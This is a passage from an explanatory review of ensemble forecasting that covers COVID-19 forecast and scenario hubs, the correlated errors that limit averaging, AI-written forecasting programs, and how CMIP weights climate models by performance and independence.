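Training worked for deaths because a few models, such as Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, forecast deaths well month after month. Ray and colleagues attribute this consistency to the data. People who die of COVID-19 have usually been counted as cases some weeks earlier, so a model that uses case counts can predict a change in deaths. The trained ensemble beat the equally weighted median in nearly every week, and the hub adopted trained weights for its death forecasts in November 2021.

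Taylor and Taylor (2022) also found gains from weighting when they compared ways of combining the hub's forecasts in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*. Their leading method for weekly deaths weighted models by the inverse of their past scores, so a model with half the average error of another got twice the weight. It was about 12% better than the mean at forecasting 95% intervals. But the mean is an easy benchmark, and the unweighted median also beat the mean by 7% across all intervals. For cumulative deaths, the median was the most accurate method overall.

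*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) combined 22 models' forecasts of deaths in 2021 using a method designed for panels of experts, which gives more weight to those whose answers are better calibrated and more informative. The resulting ensemble was better calibrated than the CDC's, but the CDC's gave narrower and so more informative ranges.

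Trained weights are therefore worth trying when some forecasters stay more accurate than others for longer than it takes to identify them. The hub could check this for deaths using outcomes from 50 states every week. A timeline model that forecasts only the date when an automated coder will arrive can be checked against just one outcome.

### The failure on cases

Hospitals and health departments had more use for case forecasts than for death forecasts, because cases rise first, but the case forecasts were much less reliable. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from 24 teams. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at the state level, and 11 did nationally. The hub's ensemble was among them at both levels.

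Coverage was worse than that average when forecasts were most needed. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals for states and territories contained fewer than half of the outcomes, even one week ahead. Coverage also dropped below half as the Delta and Omicron waves grew.

To study the pattern, Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into four phases using the reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects at a given time. Weeks were "increasing" if this number was above 1 with at least 90% probability, and "decreasing" if it was below 1 with at least the same probability. "Peaks" were the weeks between a rise and a decline, and "nadirs" were those between a decline and a rise.

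Most models scored worst when cases were rising and next worst when cases were falling. The baseline never predicts a change, but it beat most teams in both phases because its prediction intervals were wider. The models also tended to be late in predicting changes. They predicted increases most often at peaks, when growth was about to end, and often predicted further decline at low points, just before cases rose again.

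The organisers narrowed their claims as the evidence came in. In September 2021 the hub limited its main ensemble's case forecasts to one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts after those of December 2021, which had the worst scores of the whole period. For most places, the reported number of cases fell outside their 95% interval at every forecast horizon.

One model, LNQ-ens1, did better than the ensemble on nearly every measure. It combined three machine-learning models, and its developers reset the weights by hand each week. It was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes for counties, states and the nation. Its developers stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so it was never tested on the Delta or Omicron waves. They also described it too briefly for readers to tell whether the models, the data or the manual weighting explained its performance.

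### Why averaging did not help

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. If half the models forecast 1,000 cases too many and half forecast 1,000 too few, the average is right. But at the start of a wave, most models erred in the same direction, because they extended the recent trend and had no reliable early sign that it would change. Only three of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period.

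Different weights could not have fixed this. At any quantile, a median or weighted average lies between the lowest and highest values the teams submitted, so if every team's 97.5th percentile is below the eventual number of cases, the ensemble's is too. A linear pool has the same limit at each quantile, although it would have kept more of the spread between the teams.

Using the median gave Karlen-pypm's early warning of the Delta wave almost no influence on the ensemble, but it also limited the effect of that model's later overshooting. An organiser who wants to preserve such warnings can publish the individual forecasts alongside the ensemble, as the US hub did, so that users can at least see that one team disagrees.

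The cost of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose N models are unbiased and equally accurate, each has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one model's error tells nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss together. Then

standard deviation of the average's error = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

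Adding models shrinks only the second term. The table gives the error of the average as a fraction of a single model's error.

| Correlation between models' errors | 2 models | 28 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The last two correlations come from the hub's case forecasts. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) measured how closely the errors of a subset of the models moved together. The average correlation was about 0.60. When they sorted the models into three groups, the average within a group was 0.82, and some pairs exceeded 0.95. At a correlation of 0.60, 28 models reduce the error less than two independent models would.

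These correlations overstate how much the models copied one another. Every model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome, so an unforeseeable event pushes all the errors in the same direction. Even teams with entirely separate methods would have somewhat correlated errors. Dudley and Eisenberg also had to compare different pairs over different periods, because teams joined and left. The contrast between the groups is still informative, since such events would affect all of them.

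### Rewarding independence

Dudley and Eisenberg blame the incentives. Teams tune their models to minimise their own error, usually on the same surveillance data, and hubs rank them by that error. A team can rise in the rankings by refining a method that others already use, while a less accurate model with a new source of information gets little credit.

A small example shows why that model might deserve more. Suppose three models' forecasts of one week's cases have errors of +10, +9 and −12. The third model has the largest error, but adding it to the first two reduces the error of their average forecast from +9.5 to +2.3. Removing the first model would then reduce the error further, to −1.5, because that model mostly repeats the second. A hub could measure each model's contribution this way over many weeks, by comparing the ensemble's score with and without it. Kim, Ray and Reich had already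 proposed judging models by their contribution to the ensemble.

Dudley and Eisenberg recommend that hubs publish such contributions together with the correlations between models' errors. They suggest that modellers penalise a new model during training if its errors resemble the ensemble's, and that hubs combine forecasts within groups of similar models before combining the groups. They would still require every model to beat a simple baseline, because a random forecast is also independent of the other models.

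They support these proposed changes with a calculation, but they do not show that a hub run this way would forecast better. The calculation overstates the benefit because it divides the average error by the number of models, while independence reduces the error only by a factor of the square root of that number, as the first row of the table shows. They also acknowledge that correlations change over time, so weights that reward independence could be unstable in the same way as weights that reward accuracy.

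### Models written by AI

AI systems can now produce many epidemic models. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program. The system scores each version on past data and uses a search procedure to select which versions to develop further. For each forecast date in the 2024–25 season, the system chose the program that had done best over the previous six weeks. Its forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions had an average WIS of 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

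The researchers ran this test after the season, using data as revised by May 1, 2025, whereas the hub's teams had worked with the first reported counts. If a state first reported 60 admissions and later corrected the figure to 100, the teams had to forecast from 60, while Google's programs could use 100.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, used Google's files to measure how much this mattered. They grouped the forecasts by how much the latest available count later changed. A ratio below 1 means Google's forecasts did better.

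| Later change in the latest count | Google's WIS ÷ hub ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|
| At most 1% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 0.89 |

Google's program and the hub's ensemble were equally accurate where the counts had barely changed. The nine combinations of state and week with the largest corrections, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of Google's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that the 11% improvement came from the corrected data. Matching the ensemble was still a considerable achievement for a program that an AI system had written.

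A later test avoided this problem because a revised version of the system submitted forecasts to the hubs in real time during the 2025–26 season, before anyone knew the outcomes or the corrections. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, report that the system's forecasts consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). Bracher and Funk note that it topped the rankings for all three diseases. The revised system averaged several models, whereas the earlier one had used only the best one, so combining models remained useful even when AI wrote them.

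Martinson and colleagues call their models methodologically diverse, but the models may not be independent, since two programs can use different methods and still miss the same turning point. These programs come from one system, which selects them by their scores on past data. Some also derive from known models. In the earlier study, Google's system rebuilt eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions, improving on six of them, and then created hybrids from pairs of models. A hybrid will probably share some errors with the two models it combines, so adding it to an ensemble that already contains both may contribute little.

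The real-time success doesn't settle the question, because an ensemble of near-copies of one excellent model could also top the rankings. A direct test would compare the error correlations among the AI-written models with those among human teams' models on the same forecasts. The human standard is not very demanding, given the correlation of 0.60 for cases.

A system of this kind could also make it easier to vary the models deliberately. A hub depends on the models volunteers submit, whereas the operator of an AI system can request one built on a particular theory. Martinson and colleagues use an automated judge to check that the resulting program follows that theory. Because the operator chooses the score that the search maximises, the operator could also penalise errors that resemble those of the existing ensemble. Such a search could find neglected uses of the available data, but if no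 data series gives early warning of a new wave, all the programs it writes will still miss the start.

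## The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The COVID-19 Forecast Hub mainly forecast up to four weeks ahead, but in late 2020 American health agencies had to plan for the next six months, including how to roll out the first vaccines and how long to keep restrictions such as mask mandates. Cases over that period would depend on policy, behaviour and new variants, none of which anyone could predict well.

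Officials comparing two policies need a separate distribution of outcomes for each. Even an accurate forecast gives only one distribution, which already includes the forecaster's guess about what the government will do. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that a scenario projection gives the probability of each outcome if certain conditions hold, usually without assigning a probability to those conditions.

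Projections can differ far more between scenarios that assume different conditions than within a single scenario. *hubEnsembles* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2024), a guide to software for combining models, shows one model's projections of US COVID-19 cases 26 weeks after March 2021. The medians for its four scenarios range from about 1,500 to 100,000 cases. Within the lowest scenario, the 50% interval is only about 1,100 to 1,900.

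### The pilot

Modellers tried this approach in May 2020 in a pilot called Multiple Models for Outbreak Decision Support (MMODS). Sixteen groups used 17 models to project six months of the epidemic in a generic US county of 100,000 people. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* compares four rules for reopening non-essential workplaces. The table shows medians from an equally weighted linear pool.

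| Rule for reopening | Infections | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for all six months | 8,500 | 184 |
| Reopen when new cases fall to 5% of their peak | 16,400 | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 26,000 | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | 0 |

Waiting to reopen until cases fell to 5% of their peak nearly doubled projected infections compared with staying closed, though the organisers had thought it might be almost as safe. Estimates of the number of infections under each rule varied widely between models, but immediate reopening was the worst option in every model. An official who only wanted to rank the options therefore needed fewer models than one deciding how many hospital beds to prepare.

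Each group projected the outcomes twice, with a discussion in between to clear up misunderstandings while preserving real scientific disagreement. The organisers showed everyone the first results without naming the groups, which revealed that groups had counted "days closed" from different dates. Their answers therefore differed even for the rule of staying closed, where the answer was 184 days by definition. In the second round they all gave the same answer for that rule.

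The organisers later compared the projections with 84 counties of similar size that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. The median county had 48 deaths, and half of the counties had between 27 and 71. The pool had projected a median of 73, with a 50% interval of 12 to 228. This is a weak test, because an interval that wide would have fitted many outcomes and the comparison covers just one of the four rules.

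### How the hub designed its scenarios

The Scenario Modeling Hub began in December 2020 and repeated this kind of exercise throughout the pandemic. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) covers the first 16 rounds, 14 of which the Hub published. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. Most of their models simulated how infection spreads. A model that only extends past trends cannot represent a new vaccination policy.

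Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by combining two factors with two settings each. Each factor was either a decision, such as who should get a booster, or an uncertainty outside anyone's control, such as how easily a new variant spreads. Runge and colleagues classify three of the first 17 rounds as combining two decisions, six as combining a decision with an uncertainty, and eight as combining two uncertainties.

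They consider the mixed design the most important for decision makers, because it can show whether the best policy depends on the uncertain factor. Suppose that offering boosters to all adults works better than offering them only to people over 50, whether or not a new variant evades immunity. Officials can then choose the broader programme without waiting to learn more about the variant.

The hub used such a design in 2022 to study boosters. Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023) report in *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs* that broad vaccination of adults would cut hospital admissions by more than 20% compared with vaccinating only those aged 50 and over. A CDC advisory committee drew on the hub's projections when it recommended boosters for most of the population.

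Adding factors quickly makes the exercise unmanageable, since three factors with two settings each require eight scenarios. The hub therefore fixed some other assumptions for all teams, such as how well vaccines prevented illness, and let each team choose the rest. If the teams chose differently, the ensemble could reflect a range of views.

### The Delta round

The seventh round shows what could happen when they did not. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes how nine teams used data up to July 3, 2021 to project the effect of the Delta variant over the rest of the year. The scenarios assumed that vaccination would level off at either 70% or 80% of people aged 12 and over, and that Delta was either 40% or 60% more transmissible than the earlier Alpha variant.

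The 60% setting was close to most estimates of Delta's advantage. The table compares the actual peak of the wave with the median projections from the two scenarios that used that setting.

| National peak, per week | 80% vaccinated | 70% vaccinated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 349,000 | 414,000 | 1,150,000 |
| Hospital admissions | 46,000 | 56,000 | 87,000 |
| Deaths | 4,700 | 6,000 | 14,000 |

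The hub correctly warned of a national wave in late summer, two months before it peaked. However, cases peaked at nearly three times the median of the more pessimistic scenario. The 95% interval for the peak, 140,000 to 1,525,000, was wide enough to include the actual peak, but weekly cases were above the projected 95% intervals for the first nine weeks.

As in the pilot, the models were more reliable for ranking outcomes than for estimating their size. Seven of the ten states with the highest projected case rates for July were among the ten with the highest actual rates.

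Wrong assumptions about vaccination can't explain the shortfall. Howerton and colleagues found that actual coverage was higher than either setting, which should have led to fewer cases than projected. Truelove and colleagues list several other possible causes, including changes in behaviour and faster spread between people. They stress that eight of the nine teams assumed immunity would not fade, which left too few people open to infection in their models. The scenarios had not specified whether immunity would fade, so the teams made this choice themselves.

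For a decision about vaccination, the difference between scenarios mattered most. The hub projected that reaching 80% coverage instead of 70% would prevent about 1.5 million cases and 21,000 deaths by the end of the year. Nobody can check this estimate directly, because the country could follow only one path. Truelove and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have been larger, since the models had underestimated the whole wave.

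### Scoring a conditional projection

RespiCompass, a European scenario hub, describes scenario projections as "thought exercises" rather than predictions. A team can still be wrong about what would follow from the stated conditions, but this is hard to tell because those conditions almost never hold exactly. A gap between projection and outcome may come from the assumptions, the model or both.

*Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* (2025) separates these two errors by asking what the model would have projected for the conditions that actually occurred. Let P(s) be the projection for a scenario, P(r) the projection for the real conditions, and y the outcome. Then

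P(s) − y = [P(s) − P(r)] + [P(r) − y]

The first bracket is the error due to the scenario's assumptions, and the second is the error due to the model.

Suppose a model projects 100 deaths if 70% of people get vaccinated and 80 deaths if 80% do, but 75% get vaccinated and 120 people die. Linear interpolation between the two scenarios gives 90 deaths at 75% coverage, so the model's error was 30 deaths. The 70% scenario was only 20 deaths too low because its assumption of low vaccination raised the projection and offset a third of the model's error, much as in the Delta round.

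Teams can find P(r) by rerunning their models with the real conditions or, as here, by estimating it from the scenarios they have already run. Both methods require measurements of those conditions. AI forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown would need to be rerun or re-estimated in the same way if a slowdown occurred.

Howerton and colleagues looked for projections whose scenario conditions had come close to holding, rather than rerunning the models. They began with 400 projection weeks across the 14 published rounds and discarded 79 because a variant missing from the scenarios had become dominant. For each remaining week, they chose the scenario closest to actual vaccination coverage and to later estimates of the variant's properties. If they could not choose between two scenarios, they weighted both equally. They called the results "plausible scenario-weeks". They could score only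 292 weeks because some rounds extended beyond March 2023, when the data on cases and deaths ended.

They also checked whether the two settings of each factor bracketed the true value, as 70% and 80% would bracket a coverage of 75%. The settings did for 14 of the 19 factors they could assess. Most of the factors they could not assess concerned compliance with restrictions or the ability of later variants to evade immunity, for which they had no suitable data.

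### What the evaluation found

The next table gives the results for the plausible scenario-weeks, with coverage measured across all rounds and locations. The ensemble is a version of the linear pool. A WIS ratio below 1 means the ensemble performed better.

| Target | Ensemble's 95% coverage | Median model's 95% coverage | Ensemble's WIS ÷ "no change" | Ensemble's WIS ÷ four-week forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
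| Cases | 79% | 40% | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Hospital admissions | 80% | 42% | 0.61 | 1.41 |
| Deaths | 78% | 42% | 0.42 | 2.04 |

Combining the models roughly doubled coverage, although the ensemble was still overconfident. It had the best score in 19 of 42 combinations of round and target, more than any single model.

The "no change" baseline is easy to beat over several months, but the other comparison, the Forecast Hub's ensemble from four weeks before each outcome, is much harder. A January projection for June, for example, is compared with a forecast made in May. Scoring worse than that forecast is no great failure, since it did not exist when the projections came out. However, Howerton and colleagues chose the plausible scenarios with hindsight, which gave the projections an advantage the forecasts did not have.

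The projections predicted turning points poorly. The ensemble's median correctly showed whether numbers were rising, flat or falling 43% of the time, the same as the four-week forecast and better than the 33% expected from guessing. But it identified only 24% of the increases.

If the models had been well calibrated and the plausible scenarios were the right ones, projections for those scenarios should have scored best, but they did so in only 24 of the 42 combinations. In the others, less realistic assumptions produced better scores, so the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Individual rounds show how errors in assumptions and errors in models can occur separately.

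| Round | Accuracy of the assumptions | Accuracy of the projections |
|---|---|---|
| 7: Delta | Transmissibility within range, vaccination too low | Far too low |
| 11 and 12: first Omicron wave | Transmissibility and severity within range | Better than the four-week forecast for cases and admissions |
| 13: fading immunity | Rate of fading within range | Poor, and worse further ahead |
| 16: boosters in late 2022 | Vaccination too high in both settings | Good scores, but less accurate on the timing of waves |

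In Round 13 the teams agreed on how long immunity lasted on average and on the minimum protection that remained, but their projections differed greatly because some models were very sensitive to how immunity declined over time. Models that share a scenario can therefore still disagree widely because of their structure. Round 16's projections, by contrast, scored well despite the error in booster coverage, which suggests that the error had little effect on the outcome.

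### When an unforeseen variant arrived

Variants that the scenarios had not included became dominant during seven of the 14 published rounds, on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16). The hub took about five weeks to turn finished scenarios into published projections, which shortened the time the projections were useful. Omicron made Round 10 obsolete before the hub could release it.

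The hub then published new projections on December 31, 2021, and revised them 11 days later. Early data from South Africa helped the organisers choose realistic settings for Omicron. Howerton and colleagues also think this wave was easier to project than most, because the variant infected many people who already had immunity and because behaviour stayed fairly stable.

From Round 13 onwards, the scenarios allowed for hypothetical variants that could evade immunity. Howerton and colleagues treated those rounds as valid throughout, but they had no data to check how strongly the real variants evaded immunity. Scenarios about a broad class of variants stay relevant longer than scenarios about one named variant, partly because they are harder to contradict.

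### Choosing a pooling rule by what disagreement means

Officials usually have to act before anyone can score the projections, and projections for rejected policies may never be scored. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton and colleagues propose a way to choose a pooling rule without scores, starting from the reason the models disagree.

Models may disagree because they represent different hypotheses about how the epidemic works, such as whether immunity lasts. That disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the future, and the linear pool preserves it. If the models are instead all noisy estimates of a single distribution, they disagree because of sampling error, and the quantile average cancels much of it.

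Howerton and colleagues tested this argument on simulated outbreaks in a population of 1,000. They used four models with different average transmission rates. Two assumed that immunity lasts, and two assumed that it fades after 26 weeks on average. The team combined the models' projections and scored them against 10,000 simulated outcomes, using a proper score that the WIS approximates. Immunity faded in half of the outcomes.

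For total infections over a year, the linear pool scored better in 84% of the outcomes. If immunity lasts, nobody can catch the disease twice, so infections cannot exceed 1,000. If immunity fades, infections will probably reach 1,500 to 2,000 unless the disease dies out after the first wave. The linear pool kept both possibilities, while the quantile average put much of its probability between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that is unlikely under either theory.

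For the highest weekly number of infections, the quantile average scored better in 54% of the outcomes. The largest wave came before immunity faded, so the structural disagreement hardly mattered and the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. When the true rate was the average of the models' rates, so that their differences resembled sampling error, the quantile average scored better 71% of the time. The best pooling rule therefore depended on the question, even for the same four models and the same outbreak.

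Howerton and colleagues also tried giving all four models the same structure. When every model assumed lasting immunity, the two rules produced similar forecasts. They warn that real modellers may agree because they share the same ignorance, and the Delta round is an example. When every model allowed for both lasting and fading immunity, the two rules again produced similar forecasts, which now included the effect of fading immunity. Persuading each team to model both possibilities can therefore matter more than choosing a pooling rule.

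Both rules can mislead when used in the wrong situation. A linear pool of noisy estimates exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may encourage needlessly drastic measures. A quantile average of rival theories can leave officials unprepared for what happens if either theory is right. Real ensembles often contain both kinds of disagreement, and modellers may not document their assumptions well enough for anyone to tell the two apart. Howerton and colleagues suggest that some ensembles may need one rule within groups of similar models and another across groups. They also recommend checking whether a different rule would change the decision.

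The simulation supports the logic of the argument, but it cannot show which kind of disagreement a real ensemble contains. The true transmission rate and behaviour of immunity also always lay within the range the simulation's models covered, which was not the case for most teams in the Delta round.

### The trimmed pool

The Scenario Modeling Hub at first combined its models by taking the median at each quantile, like the Forecast Hub. In spring 2021 its organisers decided that their models were better understood as different hypotheses and switched to a linear pool. A plain linear pool can become extremely wide if one model is an outlier, so they used a trimmed version.

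At each possible value of the outcome, the trimmed pool drops the highest and lowest cumulative probabilities and averages the rest. Suppose five models estimate the chance that weekly cases will stay below 100,000 at 5%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The plain pool averages all five and gives 37%, while the trimmed pool drops the 5% and the 90% and gives 30%. At 200,000 cases it might drop two different models, so a model that is extreme in one part of the range can still contribute elsewhere.

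In the simulations, Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate. For the peak, trimming improved the linear pool in 69% of outcomes, although a quantile average usually did even better. For total infections, one of the two linear pools scored best in 70% of outcomes, and it was more often the trimmed one. Results were similar for the hub's real projections, where the trimmed pool scored better than both the untrimmed pool and the median.

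Trimming affects a small ensemble more, since removing two of four models discards half the information at each value. Loo and colleagues report that the hub typically preferred the plain pool when few teams took part or when uncertainty was especially high.

### Influenza and RSV

The hub extended its work to influenza in August 2022, after COVID-19 precautions had kept the disease unusually rare for two years. CDC's *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States* describes four scenarios that combined higher or lower population immunity with higher or lower vaccine impact. The first projections, in September, pointed to more hospital admissions than in recent seasons. With low immunity, the peak could match the peaks of the larger pre-pandemic seasons.

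*Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support* proposes a way to update such projections without asking every team to rerun its model. Teams submit many simulated epidemics, and as data arrive, the method selects those that match the data so far. The paper tests this method on the hub's influenza projections for 2023–24 and 2024–25. The selection makes the projections more like forecasts, because the data now help determine which assumptions the projections rely on.

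The Scenario Modeling Hub planned four RSV scenarios for 2023–24 that varied the protection from new treatments for infants and vaccines for older adults. It added a fifth with neither so that officials could see how much difference the new products made.

A separate modelling study, *Annual Hospitalizations for COVID-19, Influenza, and Respiratory Syncytial Virus, United States, 2023–2024*, compared its RSV scenarios with what happened that season. The scenario with transmission at its pre-pandemic rate and low use of the new products projected 95,000 hospital admissions (95% interval 52,000 to 157,000), but the actual total was 178,000. The modellers later estimated that transmission had returned to its pre-pandemic level among children but may have been higher among older people than in the previous season. Each scenario used a single high or low setting for everyone, so none included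 that combination.

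## The climate model intercomparison project

Climate projections run to 2100, so nobody can score them the way the COVID-19 hubs scored theirs. Climate scientists run many models under identical conditions and compare the results with each other and with the past climate. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) has organised this work since 1995. "Coupled" models simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, relies on CMIP's results in its reports.

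### Common experiments and an open archive

Each modelling centre builds its model differently. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) explains that CMIP has all the centres run the same experiments, so that scientists can see where the models agree and differ. A small core of experiments stays the same from one phase of the project to the next. In one of them, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year and doubles after about 70 years. The warming at that point is the model's transient climate response, or TCR. A related measure, equilibrium climate sensitivity, is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause once the deep ocean had finished warming.

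Other experiments simulate the climate since 1850 or project it under shared emissions scenarios. Like the Scenario Modeling Hub's scenarios, these are conditional and have no assigned probabilities. CMIP also recommends common input data on greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. Many past projections started from the same carbon dioxide concentrations because about a third of the models could not calculate concentrations from emissions, according to ClimateForesight's *The “hot model” problem*.

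The centres publish their output in a common format in an open archive, so researchers can study dozens of models without running any. One drawback, according to Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*, is that the centres bear most of the cost while much of the scientific credit goes to the people who analyse the data.

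Two models given the same inputs can still produce different results because their structures differ and because the climate is chaotic, which makes even runs of a single model diverge. Centres measure this chaotic variability by running a model several times from slightly different starting states. In the sixth phase of CMIP (CMIP6), some centres submitted a single run and others submitted 50.

### An ensemble of opportunity

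CMIP accepts any simulation that follows its rules. CMIP6 included more than 60 separately named models, compared with about 40 in CMIP5. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023) call the result an "ensemble of opportunity" in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*. CMIP contains whatever the participating centres had the resources to build and run. Some new groups run a version of an existing model, and established centres often submit several versions of their own. A representative sample of structural uncertainty would instead consist of distinct models that each took a different but plausible approach, with the same number of runs from each.

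The share of CMIP models that project a result is therefore not the probability of that result. If 12 of 60 models project a very dry future for a region, the chance of that future is not necessarily 20%, because the 12 could be variants of one model, and the count leaves out any plausible structure that nobody has built.

### Copied code and family trees

Climate models share ideas, code and sometimes whole components. Their documentation records some of this ancestry, but related models also tend to produce similar output. In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) used that similarity to draw a family tree of 33 CMIP6 models. They measured the distance between each pair of models' maps of average temperature and air pressure for 1980 to 2014, then grouped the closest models step by step.

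The tree always grouped models that had a common origin or shared components. Low-resolution and high-resolution versions of the German model MPI-ESM were close together, as were models from other institutions that used the same atmospheric component. Two versions of the Canadian model CanESM5 were about as close as two runs of a single model. But models from the same institution were not always similar. Two Japanese models from the MIROC group were far from each other and even further from everything else.

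Merrifield and colleagues used similar distances to sort models into families and then weighted each family equally. This lowered the median climate sensitivity of CMIP6 by 0.43°C compared with counting every run, because large families had inflated the high end of the distribution.

### How many models an ensemble is worth

Related models tend to make similar errors, which limits the benefit of averaging, as in the COVID-19 case forecasts. Squaring the formula for those forecasts gives the variance for n models whose errors have variance σ² and correlation ρ:

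variance of the average's error = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent models would give a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent models that would do as well:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Thirty models with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 30 ÷ 15.5, or about two. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | 10 models | 30 models | 60 models | Unlimited models |
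|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | unlimited |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula treats all pairs of models alike, but real ensembles contain families of related models. If three of four models are identical and the fourth is independent, a plain average is equivalent to 1.6 independent models. Giving half the weight to the family and half to the fourth model raises this to two.

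Climate scientists also cannot measure the correlation directly, because they do not yet know the errors in projections for 2100. They infer the correlation from similarities in the models' code and simulations of the past. The formula also assumes that the models share no bias.

### Whether agreement confirms a result

Merrifield and colleagues, citing the philosopher Wendy Parker, argue that agreement between models indicates a robust result only if the models use different approaches. Scientists often treat agreement as a sign of robustness, but agreement among near-copies shows only that one model produces the same result repeatedly.

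Agreement among models is weaker evidence when the models are copies or share a flaw. Suppose a region is equally likely to become drier or not, and a model predicts drying 80% of the time when it is coming and 40% of the time when it isn't. One prediction of drying doubles the odds and raises the probability to 67%. If five independent models predict drying, the odds double five times and the probability rises to 97%. If the five models are copies, it stays at 67%. If all five share a flaw that would make them predict drying regardless, their agreement is no evidence and the probability remains 50%.

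In 2011 Parker concluded that the usual arguments did not show that agreement among the climate models of the day made a prediction likely to be true, or even justified much more confidence in it. Her reason was that nobody had shown that the models covered enough of the plausible structures or would be unlikely to agree on something false. Elisabeth Lloyd, another philosopher of science, argues that agreement can be evidence for a causal core that the models share, such as the physics of greenhouse gases. In her account, this happens when models that differ in their other assumptions all reproduce observed warming, and separate evidence supports those assumptions.

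The strength of Lloyd's argument therefore depends on what the models have in common. The argument is strong for the claim that greenhouse gases warm the planet, because basic physics and observations independently support that claim. It is weaker for estimates of how much the planet will warm by 2100, which depend on how the models approximate clouds too small for them to simulate.

The CMIP6 models probably share an error. In recent decades the western Pacific warmed strongly while the eastern Pacific cooled slightly, but the models on average simulated the opposite pattern. Dunne and colleagues report that the observed trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean lie at the edge of or outside the range of CMIP6 simulations. As with the COVID-19 case forecasts, reweighting cannot correct an error that every model shares.

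### Weighting by performance and independence

Brunner and colleagues give more weight to models that resemble the observed climate and less to models that resemble each other. Before rescaling so that all the weights sum to 1, the weight of model i is

wᵢ = exp(−(Dᵢ/σD)²) ÷ [1 + sum over all other models j of exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/σS)²)]

The numerator measures performance. Dᵢ is the distance between the model and observations, and σD sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. Brunner and colleagues set σD to 0.43, so a model at that distance gets a numerator of 0.37, and a model twice as far away gets 0.018, about one twentieth as much.

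Half of the distance comes from the temperature trend between 1980 and 2014, and the rest comes from the geographical patterns and the variability of temperature and air pressure. The trend is the best single predictor of a model's future warming, but it is noisy because runs of one model can differ in their trends about as much as different models do. Using several measures makes it less likely that a model gets a high weight by chance.

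The denominator increases with the number of models closely related to model i. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j, and σS determines how close two models must be to count as related. An exact copy is at distance zero and adds 1 to the denominator, while a very distant model adds almost nothing. Brunner and colleagues set σS at 0.54 using repeated runs of the same model, which they knew to be duplicates apart from chaotic variability.

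Suppose three identical models and one unrelated model match observations equally well, so all four have a numerator of 1. Each copy has a denominator of 3, one for itself and one for each of the other two copies, and the unrelated model has a denominator of 1. The unscaled weights are therefore 1/3 for each copy and 1 for the unrelated model. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives each copy 1/6 and the unrelated model 1/2, so the three copies together have the same weight as the unrelated model. If the copies project 5°C of warming and the unrelated model projects 3°C, the plain average is 4.5°C and the weighted average is 4°C.

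Brunner and colleagues checked this on the real ensemble by entering an extra run of one model as though it were a new model. When they duplicated MIROC6, which has no close relatives, its weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. When they duplicated the high-resolution MPI-ESM, its weight fell by only about 20%, because it already had several relatives. Those relatives lost weight too, as did one model with no obvious connection to the family.

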